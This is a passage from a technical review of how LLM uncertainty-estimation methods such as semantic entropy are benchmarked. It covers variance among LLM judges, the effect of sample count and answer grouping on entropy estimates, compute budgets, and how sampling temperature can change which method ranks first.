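To measure the spread, they collected 14 judge verdicts on every answer and computed an AUROC from each set of labels. They then drew n of these scores at random, with replacement, averaged them, and repeated this 100 times. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the score reached 0.04 in some combinations of dataset and model, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly ±0.08. Averaging over four judges about halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

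In the main experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, semantic entropy beat length-normalised entropy by 0.026 on TriviaQA. A difference in judges could easily produce a gap of that size between two papers. The judge is less likely to explain a gap within one paper, because all the methods share the same labels and a harsh judge may lower every score together. For comparisons within a paper, the standard deviation of the difference between two methods' scores would be more useful than that of a single score.

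The halving is also expected, because averaging four independent draws halves the standard deviation, and this procedure draws independently from a fixed pool of 14 scores. The halving shows how quickly the average settles for that pool, but not whether it settles on the right value.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Part of the spread arises because the same judge can give different verdicts when it is run again. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) studied aisev, an open-source program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program doesn't set a temperature for its LLM judge, so the model provider's default of 1.0 applies. Over 20 identical runs, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on items near the decision boundary disagreed up to about half the time.

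Setting the temperature to 0, which restricts the model to its most likely token, helped but did not solve the problem. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, and the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found a similar result for judges comparing the safety of two texts. The paper attributes this to small numerical differences in the software running the model, which can change a verdict when the judge rates both options almost equally.

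Researchers cannot always lower the temperature. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which tested models as graders of students' programming notebooks, the GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. Over five runs, GPT-5 gave identical scores for 13.0 per cent of 23 students, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) isolates the effect of temperature better because it ran the same 11 essay-scoring judges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Sampling accounted for between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between repeated runs, depending on the judge.

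How often verdicts change also depends on the model and the task:

- Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. On which of two conversations was better, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time.
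- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. It took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict with 95 per cent probability. The order of the two answers varied between runs, so the figure includes the judges' preference for a position as well as random variation.
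- In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five runs at temperature 0 gave identical marks for 89 to 94 per cent of 1,151 structured questions. No essay received the same marks in every run.

Checking a short answer against a reference is closer to marking a structured physics question than to marking an essay. The higher rates of label change come from borderline items or evenly matched pairs, and probably overstate how often labels change on a dataset such as TriviaQA. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the prompt substantially affected a judge's labels, while temperature had a fairly minor effect. Rerunning one judge with one prompt would therefore miss much of the variation.

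### Averaging scores over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose a procedure called SP-MoJI, for selective prediction using a mixture of judges and instructions. It works as follows:

1. Compute the uncertainty of every answer once, and keep these values fixed.
2. Have one judge, with one prompt, label all the answers.
3. Compute each method's AUROC from those labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other judge models, other prompts and fresh samples.
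5. Average each method's AUROCs.

Another option is to combine the judges' labels first, for example by majority vote, and compute a single AUROC. This can give a different result from averaging the judges' AUROCs. Suppose four answers have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and three judges all accept the answer at 0.1 and reject the one at 0.8. Two of the judges also accept the answer at 0.3 and reject the one at 0.6, so their labels each give an AUROC of 1. The third judge rejects the answer at 0.3 and accepts the one at 0.6, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The average is 0.92. A majority vote overrules the third judge on both answers, so the AUROC is 1.

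Averaging scores across judges keeps their disagreement in the result, and the individual scores show how much the conclusion depends on the judge. Averaging also gives researchers less room to pick a judge that favours their method, provided the set of judges is fixed in advance. The cost is modest, with Ielanskyi and colleagues estimating about $40 in model fees for all their experiments.

Averaging scores across judges does not undo the shrinkage caused by random errors. If three judges each flip 10 per cent of labels independently, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.74 from each judge on average, so the mean of the three is also 0.74. A majority vote would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time and would raise the measured AUROC to 0.78. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) on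 the summary task by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning sampling off brought no such gain. Uniform shrinkage does little harm when the goal is to rank methods, and SP-MoJI's stability may matter more there. Voting has an advantage for estimating how good a method is, as long as the judges' errors are largely independent.

### Tasks with an exact check

Some tasks can be scored by a program instead of a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, and counted an answer as right only if it passed every unit test (a small program that runs the code and checks the result). They also used COLLIE, where the model must write text that meets stated constraints, such as a given number of words, and a program checks whether it does. The same answer always gets the same label, and researchers have no threshold or prompt to choose.

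Ielanskyi and colleagues also used COLLIE to test the judges, since its true labels were available. They ranked the uncertainty methods once with the exact labels and once with each approximate correctness function. Only the largest judge models, using the prompt that treats the reference as an example, produced rankings that correlated with the exact one. The prompt matters because correct answers can differ in meaning. If the task is to write a sentence of five words, "The dog slept all morning" and "Rain fell on the roof" are both correct, but a judge correctly following the same-meaning prompt would reject one if the other were the reference. Adding more judges with that prompt would repeat the mistake.

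Exact checks also have limits. Unit tests can miss a bug, and they will then miss it on every run. More importantly, a method that detects faulty code well may detect false statements about history poorly. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different tasks favoured different methods, so an exact result for code cannot replace an approximate one for factual questions.

### Errors that judges share

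Averaging judges' scores does not remove a mistake that every judge makes. Of the 16 judge settings that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, 11 use Llama 3 models and all compare answers with the same references.

A wider choice of models may help less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailing each other, contradicting each other or neither, and compared the labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

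n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The errors of more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. Both studies used tasks that leave more to interpretation than matching a short answer to a reference, so the exact numbers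 may not apply to that kind of matching.

Disagreement between judges is a useful warning that a question or its reference answer may be faulty, though it won't reveal a reference answer that is wrong but plausible. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious problems. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

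Human labels can expose errors that the judges share, if the annotators check facts as well as matching answers to references. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often a judge wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts answers, and corrects a model's measured accuracy accordingly. An AUROC can be corrected similarly when the errors are random and the classes are equal in size. Solving the earlier formula for A gives (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. When the errors depend on the question, the two error rates are not enough to make this correction. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend ranking the uncertainty methods with human labels on a sample and checking whether the judge gives a similar ranking. They found that a fairly small sample was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. A small sample will not separate two close methods, however,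 since with 50 right and 50 wrong answers an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04.

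## Semantic entropy: how the number of samples and the grouping of answers change the score

Even if every paper used the same correctness labels, scores would still depend on each uncertainty method's settings. To compute semantic entropy, researchers have to choose how many answers to sample (N) and how to decide which answers mean the same thing. Both choices change the estimate and can change where semantic entropy ranks against other methods.

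### Why few samples give too low an entropy

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, each with a different meaning. The true semantic entropy is ln 4 = 1.386. Discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the number of sampled answers in each meaning group, is much lower when the sample is small. With one answer there is only one group, so the estimate is 0. Two answers have the same meaning with probability 1/4, which gives an estimate of 0, and different meanings with probability 3/4, which gives ln 2 = 0.693. The expected estimate from two answers is therefore 0.75 × 0.693 = 0.520.

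Part of the shortfall comes from meanings that the sample missed. The rest comes from chance unevenness. Ten answers may cover all four meanings, but they cannot split evenly among them, and uneven counts have a lower entropy than even ones. These errors do not cancel out over many questions, because entropy is a concave function: the expected estimate is never above the true value. For larger N, the usual approximation is

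expected estimate ≈ H − (K − 1) / (2N)

where H is the true entropy and K is the number of possible meanings. The table compares it with the expected estimate for the four-meaning question.

| N | Expected estimate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.114 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 1.014 | 1.086 |
| 10 | 1.215 | 1.236 |
| 100 | 1.371 | 1.371 |

The shortfall can affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates, because it is not the same for every question. It grows with the number of meanings, so the estimates for uncertain questions are closer together than their true entropies. A question with 20 equally likely meanings has a true entropy 1.61 higher than the question with four, but the expected gap between their estimates is 0.80 at N = 10 and 0.14 at N = 2. With two samples, the two questions get the same estimate 73 per cent of the time, because the estimate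 can only be 0 or 0.693. With five samples it can take seven values, and with ten about 40.

### Measuring and correcting the shortfall

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They drew questions from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, the biomedical set BioASQ, and POTATO, a set of 131 questions they built so that each has several correct answers. They computed discrete semantic entropy from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 answers. Nobody knows the true entropy for a real model, so they compared each estimate with a reference value, the semantic entropy computed from 100 answers with token probabilities.

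At the sample sizes researchers normally use, discrete semantic entropy was below the 100-sample reference on average. The reference is probably a little low too, because it has the same kind of bias. By the approximation above, 100 samples underestimate the entropy by 0.015 when there are four equally likely meanings and by about 0.1 when there are 20. McCabe and colleagues defend using 100 samples by showing that each further batch of ten answers added little information well before the hundredth answer.

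They list the sample counts used in five earlier papers. Four of these, including those by Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues, used N = 10, and the fifth, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), used N = 20.

To correct the estimate, McCabe and colleagues borrowed from ecology, where researchers have to estimate how many species a limited catch has missed. If many species turned up only once, more are probably still unseen. With k meaning groups in the sample, f₁ of them containing a single answer, the Good–Turing estimates are

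coverage C = 1 − f₁/N

number of meanings = k / C

A corrected entropy then uses the coverage:

H = −Σ C p log(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)^N)

Here p is the share of sampled answers in a group. Multiplying p by C reserves some probability for meanings that don't appear in the sample. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that adjusted probability appears in the sample at least once, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two of the ten answers are alone in their groups, so C is 0.8 and the estimated number of meanings is five. The correction raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45.

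Good–Turing fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because C is then 0, and it makes no correction when every group has at least two answers. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, from Lin and colleagues, which uses the entailment probabilities between answers. They take the larger of the two estimates, or only the second if all the answers differ, and set C to k divided by that estimate.

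The correction reduced the mean squared error at N = 10 for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Dataset | Error of discrete semantic entropy | Error after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 | 33–36% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 | 33–50% |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.24–0.73 | 31–62% |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 | 52–64% |

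The mean squared error of 1.64 on BioASQ corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3, which is large given that the highest possible estimate from ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.3. Even the corrected estimates are typically off by more than 0.8.

The correction can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 gave only two different meanings in 100 answers, but the rare one happened to appear among the first ten. This raised the formula's estimate of the number of unseen meanings, and the corrected entropy came out about ten times too high.

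McCabe and colleagues separately tested how well the estimates detect wrong answers. The corrected entropy did better than the uncorrected one, but their combined estimate of the number of meanings, which doesn't involve calculating entropy, did better still. A more accurate entropy estimate is therefore not necessarily the best way to detect errors.

### A ranking that flips between two and five samples

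Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) report the most detailed scores for small N in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. They stored 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions for every combination of three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B) and four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems). They used 200 questions for training and 800 for testing. To simulate each budget from 1 to 10, they drew stored answers at random, so the judged answers and their labels were the same at every budget. They assigned the labels using a word-overlap F1 threshold of 0.5.

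With Mistral on Natural Questions, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 with one sample, 0.647 with two, 0.718 with three, 0.762 with five and 0.785 with nine. P(True) scored 0.731 on the same answers. P(True) would therefore look clearly better in a paper that used two samples, while semantic entropy would look better in a paper that used five.

The table shows the same kind of reversal on all four datasets with Mistral. In each row, one of the two methods that do not use entropy is ahead at N = 2, but discrete semantic entropy is ahead of both at N = 5.

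| Dataset | P(True) | Sequence probability | Discrete semantic entropy, N = 2 | Discrete semantic entropy, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.731 | 0.695 | 0.647 | 0.762 |
| SVAMP | 0.843 | 0.645 | 0.793 | 0.866 |
| SQuAD | 0.687 | 0.698 | 0.618 | 0.719 |
| TriviaQA | 0.647 | 0.672 | 0.638 | 0.688 |

At N = 2 the estimate has only two possible values, so the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the two samples disagree when the judged answer is wrong and how often they disagree when it is right. The AUROC of 0.647 on Natural Questions therefore corresponds to a difference of about 29 percentage points.

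Some of the leads at N = 5 are small. The margins of error that Ciosek and colleagues report reflect only the random choice of samples, which is why they are zero for P(True). The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If half of 800 judged answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.017. The 0.084 lead for P(True) on Natural Questions is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.016 lead for semantic entropy on TriviaQA may be due to chance.

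The reversal also depends on the model. With Llama 2, P(True) did worse than chance on all four datasets, and discrete semantic entropy outperformed both other methods from N = 2 onward.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, found a similar reversal with greedy answers and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Natural Questions, sequence probability scored higher than semantic entropy with two additional samples for all five Qwen models, but lower than semantic entropy with four. For Qwen2.5-7B, sequence probability scored 0.776, while semantic entropy rose from 0.753 to 0.790. The reversal did not occur for the two Gemma models or on TriviaQA, where sequence probability stayed ahead at two, four and eight additional samples.

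### Getting more out of each sample

Ciosek and colleagues also propose a Bayesian estimator, which reduces the number of samples needed. Counting treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution. The Bayesian estimator instead considers every distribution over meanings that could have produced the sample, and averages their entropies:

1. For a given number of meanings K, start with a prior belief about how the model's probability is divided among them, and update it with the observed counts.
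2. Rule out any division in which a meaning has less probability than the distinct answers already seen with that meaning, added together.
3. Average over different values of K, weighted by how often each number of meanings occurred in the 200 training questions.

With K = 4 and the paper's prior, a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, counting gives 0 when two samples agree and 0.69 when they differ. The first step of the Bayesian estimate alone gives 0.80 and 0.97. Its score for matching answers is well above 0 because two matching answers are weak evidence that a model is certain.

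The second step makes the method useful even at N = 1, where counting gives every question the same score. If the only sampled answer has probability 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, so with four meanings the entropy is at most 0.43. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the Bayesian estimator scored 0.669 from one sample, 0.169 higher than counting. Its lead fell to 0.071 at N = 2 and 0.012 at N = 8, so the apparent benefit of a better estimator also depends on the number of samples.

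The method can also use a different number of samples for each question. After each new sample, it computes the posterior variance of the entropy and stops once that variance is below a chosen threshold. Easy questions then use few samples, leaving more for hard ones. (The published stopping condition has the inequality reversed, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.)

Ciosek and colleagues report that, with adaptive stopping, they matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues using 59 per cent of the samples, or about six instead of ten. Their fixed-budget results look consistent with this reduction. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the Bayesian estimator scored 0.752 with five samples, and counting scored 0.749 with eight. But the 59 per cent refers only to samples, and the estimator also needs token probabilities and training questions, which discrete semantic entropy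 does not.

### Why AUROC can level off while calibration improves

In a more recent result, the number of samples (N) seems to affect calibration more than AUROC. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied N from 5 to 25 for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. AUROC stayed about the same, but calibration improved, with most of the gain coming by about ten samples. They measured calibration by sorting answers into equal-sized bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

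This does not conflict with the results from Ciosek and colleagues, mainly because the experiments cover different ranges of N. In the Mistral example, AUROC rose by 0.262 between one and five samples but by only 0.023 between five and nine, so an experiment that starts at five misses most of the gain. Cao and colleagues saw the same levelling off on TriviaQA. Averaged over their seven models, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.049 from two to four additional samples and by 0.002 from four to eight. For both Gemma models, it fell between four and eight.

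Calibration keeps improving with more samples because it depends on the size of the confidence score as well as how the score ranks questions. Lamb and colleagues scored confidence in the largest meaning group. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the samples, which tends to be too high when N is small. For a question with four equally likely meanings, the right confidence is 0.25, but the largest group's share averages 0.5 at N = 5 and a little over a third at N = 25. A question that the model always answers the same way gets a confidence of 1 at either N. More samples therefore bring the uncertain question's score closer to its correct value without changing the ranking, because it was already below the certain question's score.

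Their experiment also doesn't test semantic entropy directly. They took the judged answer from the largest group, so a different sample could change both the confidence and the answer, whereas Ciosek and colleagues kept the judged answer fixed. The flat AUROC is still useful evidence that five samples can be enough for ranking, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

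The calculations so far assume that the meaning groups are correct, but the groups depend on the entailment model, which labels one answer's relation to another as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that a person would group together. "Paris, the capital of France" entails "Paris", but a strict model may not label the reverse as entailment, because "Paris" contains less information.

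Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 calls to the entailment model. The standard algorithm can reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. It needs nine comparisons, or 18 calls, if all ten answers mean the same, but still needs 90 calls if they all differ. For 100 different answers, it needs 9,900 calls.

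Comparing each new answer only with the first answer in each group can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the entailment model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins its group and C starts a new one, giving an entropy of 0.64. If B comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is 0.

Wrongly merging two meanings lowers the estimated entropy, while wrongly splitting one raises it and can hide the underestimate caused by a small sample. Lamb and colleagues found that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty". If five of ten answers are "20" and the other five are "twenty", splitting them gives an estimated entropy of 0.69 when it should be 0. They also found that these models may treat nearby dates, such as 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988, as equivalent. Before grouping, they converted numbers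 to digits and dates to a standard format, a step they did not find in earlier papers.

McCabe and colleagues compared grouping methods with human judgment. GPT-4o-mini generated 100 answers to each POTATO question, and one person sorted them by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs for which each method matched that person's decision to group the two answers together or keep them apart.

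| Grouping method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked about entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Small entailment model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embedding distance, DBSCAN with radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embedding distance, DBSCAN with radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embedding distance, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 |

DBSCAN and HDBSCAN are general-purpose algorithms that group nearby points, which in this case are the embeddings of the answers. McCabe and colleagues used the small entailment model for their other experiments because it did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o-mini. On another measure, normalised mutual information, GPT-4o-mini scored higher, with 0.72 against 0.64 on questions with several meanings.

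Entropy can still be substantially wrong when agreement is 0.89. On the questions where all answers have the same meaning, every disagreement is a pair that the method wrongly separated. If a method puts one of ten equivalent answers in its own group, it separates nine of the 45 pairs, or 20 per cent, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. The comparison also relies on a single annotator and on answers from a single model.

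Cao and colleagues tested how much grouping affects error detection, although not with semantic entropy. Their method turns the meaning groups into options in a multiple-choice question and uses the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. Replacing the entailment model that forms the groups with larger versions changed the AUROC by at most 0.007, but replacing it with k-means clustering of embeddings lowered it from 0.850 to as little as 0.720 for Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions. Semantic entropy may be more sensitive than their method to small grouping errors, because it has no later step in which the model assigns probabilities to the options.

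Software errors can also affect the groups. Ciosek and colleagues started from code by Farquhar and colleagues and found two bugs in it. One bug could, in rare cases, place identical answers in different groups, because the code relied on the entailment model even when the two strings were the same.

The other bug affected sequence probabilities because the code did not store the probability of the token that ends an answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.7 or adds ", France" with probability 0.3. The full answers have probabilities 0.56 and 0.24. Without the end token's probability, "Paris" gets 0.8, which already includes the probability of the longer answer, so the two add up to 1.04. Discrete semantic entropy does not use these probabilities, so only the first bug affects it. Ciosek and colleagues fixed both bugs but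 did not report how much each fix changed the scores.

### What an equal budget should count

Comparing two methods at the same N can be unfair because N doesn't account for much of the computation. The table shows what several methods need for one question, besides generating the judged answer.

| Method | Additional answers | Entailment calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 | 0 | Token probabilities |
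| P(True), basic form | 0 | 0 | One short call to the model |
| P(True) with ten sampled answers in the prompt | 10 | 0 | One call with a longer prompt |
| Discrete semantic entropy, N = 10 | 10 | 18–90 | None |
| Bayesian estimator with adaptive stopping | About 6 on average | About 10–30 for six answers | Token probabilities, training questions |

The interpretation of the reversal described earlier depends on which form of P(True) was used. Ciosek and colleagues followed the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, who listed sampled answers in the P(True) prompt. If the prompts in the new study did the same, the P(True) score of 0.731 used more than two samples, and the comparison at N = 2 was unequal even in the number of samples.

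Counting samples makes sense when generating them takes most of the compute. Cao and colleagues argue that it does, because their entailment model is small. The argument is weaker when a large language model does the grouping, as GPT-3.5 did for Farquhar and colleagues. Ten answers of 20 tokens each require generating only 200 tokens, but 90 grouping calls with prompts of about 100 tokens each add about 9,000 tokens to process. Grouping also takes much more compute as N grows. McCabe and colleagues cite the number of calls as one reason for using only a fifth of SQuAD 2.0.

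For someone paying by the token, the number of tokens is a better measure of cost than the number of samples, provided that input and output are counted separately, since providers usually charge different prices for them. Even then, the total depends on whether the software can reuse earlier computation. If a question comes with a 500-token passage, the model must process about 5,200 tokens to produce ten short answers when it processes the passage again for each one, but only about 700 when it processes the passage once.

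Comparing methods by time can change which one does best again. A server with enough capacity can generate ten answers in parallel in little more time than one. Adaptive stopping has to examine each answer before deciding whether to request another, so six samples in sequence may keep a user waiting longer than ten in parallel.

Whether the Bayesian estimator reduces the total number of answers generated depends on how many questions the system will eventually handle. If the estimator needs all 100 stored answers for each of its 200 training questions, it requires 20,000 answers before it can be used. If it then needs about four fewer answers per question, it would make up for those 20,000 after roughly 5,000 questions.

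No single unit covers all these cases, so a paper can report AUROC at several values of N, along with the tokens, grouping calls and running time at each. Readers can then compare methods at the budget they have.

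## Changing the sampling temperature

Changing the sampling temperature changes the model's semantic entropy itself, whereas drawing too few samples gives a poor estimate of it.

### How temperature changes the entropy

Suppose a model can give three one-token answers, each with a different meaning, and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 1 the entropy is 0.80. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.35. At T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

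Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two questions has the higher entropy, and so change the AUROC. Suppose one question has answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1, the first has the higher entropy, 0.94 against 0.67. At T = 0.5, the second has the higher entropy, 0.62 against 0.28, because a low temperature nearly eliminates several weak alternatives but reduces a single strong one much less.

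Low temperatures also produce tied scores. For the question with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, ten samples all agree about 3 per cent of the time at T = 1, 38 per cent at T = 0.5 and 85 per cent at T = 0.3. When they do, discrete semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a question the model is certain about.

Very high temperatures cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 irrelevant tokens. At T = 2, the right token's probability drops to about 0.09, so the samples vary widely even though the model was nearly sure.

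*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) tested temperatures from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, for matching table cells to database entries. It measured how quickly a dataset's accuracy improves when someone corrects the most uncertain answers first. Moderate temperatures worked best. Low ones hid uncertainty, and high ones added variation that had little to do with whether the answer was right.

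Results from methods that use token probabilities also depend on whether those probabilities are taken before or after the temperature adjustment. If a researcher samples the three-answer question at T = 0.5 but averages the negative log-probabilities from T = 1, the expected result is 0.49, which is not the entropy at either temperature. If a paper reports only "T = 0.5", readers can't tell which probabilities were used.

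### The samples and the judged answer have separate temperatures

A common protocol uses a temperature of about 1.0 for the samples, and either 0.1 or greedy decoding for the answer being judged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that most existing methods did best with sampling temperatures near 1.0. But according to Lamb and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1.0. Two papers can therefore both report "semantic entropy with ten samples" and measure different quantities.

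The temperature used to generate the judged answer affects whether that answer is labelled correct. In the three-answer example, suppose the most likely answer is right. Greedy decoding always gets the question right, sampling at T = 0.1 almost always does, and sampling at T = 1 gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time. The entropy of the samples is the same in all three cases, but high entropy counts against the method when the judged answer is right and in its favour when it is wrong. If the right answer is instead the one with probability 0.2, greedy decoding always gets the question wrong and sampling at T = 1 sometimes gets it right. The overall effect on AUROC therefore depends on the model and the questions.

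Greedy decoding and T = 0.1 are close but not interchangeable. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, sampling at T = 0.1 still picks the second about 40 per cent of the time.

In some designs, changing the temperature also changes the answer being judged. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) generated a new answer to each question at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. This suits a study of how temperature affects a model's answers, but a change in AUROC could come from the confidence scores, the correctness labels or both.

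Lamb and colleagues show that an uncertainty method's AUROC can depend on which answer is judged. They tested discrete semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, at a temperature fitted to the model. The AUROC was 0.707 when they judged the greedy answer and 0.780 when they took the answer from the meaning group with the highest confidence. They attribute the improvement to using the same distribution for the answer and its uncertainty. Part of it may come from more lenient marking, since they drew up to four answers from the group and counted the response as right if any of them was right.

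### A lead that disappears at high temperature

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more detailed temperature comparisons. The method of the same name paraphrases a question nine times and has the model answer the original and each paraphrase five times. It then measures how closely the similarities among the answers match the similarities among the versions of the question. Competing methods include DegMat and kernel language entropy (KLE). DegMat, from Lin and colleagues, treats the sampled answers as a graph and measures how strongly each is connected to the rest by similarity of meaning. KLE computes an entropy from the similarities between answers without sorting them into separate groups.

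The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5-Turbo on what is probably SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Method | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Entropy | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.795 |
| DegMat | 0.569 | 0.672 | 0.730 | 0.816 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| P(True) | 0.566 | 0.522 | 0.531 | 0.545 |
| Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
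| KLE | 0.386 | 0.341 | 0.277 | 0.184 |

Inv-Entropy scores 0.198 higher than DegMat at T = 0.3 but 0.021 lower at T = 1.4. At T = 1.4, DegMat scores higher than all four variants Song and colleagues tested, although they write that their methods outperform the baselines at every temperature.

The standard errors in these rows range from 0.026 to 0.065, so the data do not establish that DegMat is better at T = 1.4. There is stronger evidence that Inv-Entropy's lead over semantic entropy shrinks, from 0.219 to 0.022 in this table and from 0.291 to 0.078 in a similar one for TriviaQA. A likely reason is that at low temperature, the samples for semantic entropy are nearly identical, while paraphrasing still makes the answers for Inv-Entropy vary.

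The error bars are wide because the test set seems to be small. Song and colleagues report sampling 1,000 questions from each dataset, which would give a standard error of about 0.015 for an AUROC near 0.77. But they report standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for semantic entropy and Inv-Entropy, which is what about 100 questions would give. Many of the percentages elsewhere in the paper are also exact multiples of 1/98, so the results probably come from about 98 questions.

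The table's caption gives the dataset as TriviaQA, but the text gives it as SciQ. SciQ is more likely, since six of the seven rival methods have the same scores at T = 0.7 as in the SciQ column of the paper's main results.

The same kind of matching exposes a larger problem in the main results. On TriviaQA, the scores listed for all seven competing methods are their scores at T = 0.3, but Inv-Entropy's score appears to come from T = 0.7. In a comparison of embedding models that uses the same settings as the main results, Inv-Entropy scores 0.792 with the embedding used in the temperature test. That is close to its 0.795 at T = 0.7 and well below its 0.870 at T = 0.3. If so, the main comparison uses one temperature for Inv-Entropy and another for the other methods. Semantic entropy, for example, is listed at 0.579 but would have scored 0.679 at T = 0.7. Inv-Entropy would still come first at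 T = 0.7, where the best of the other methods scores 0.715.

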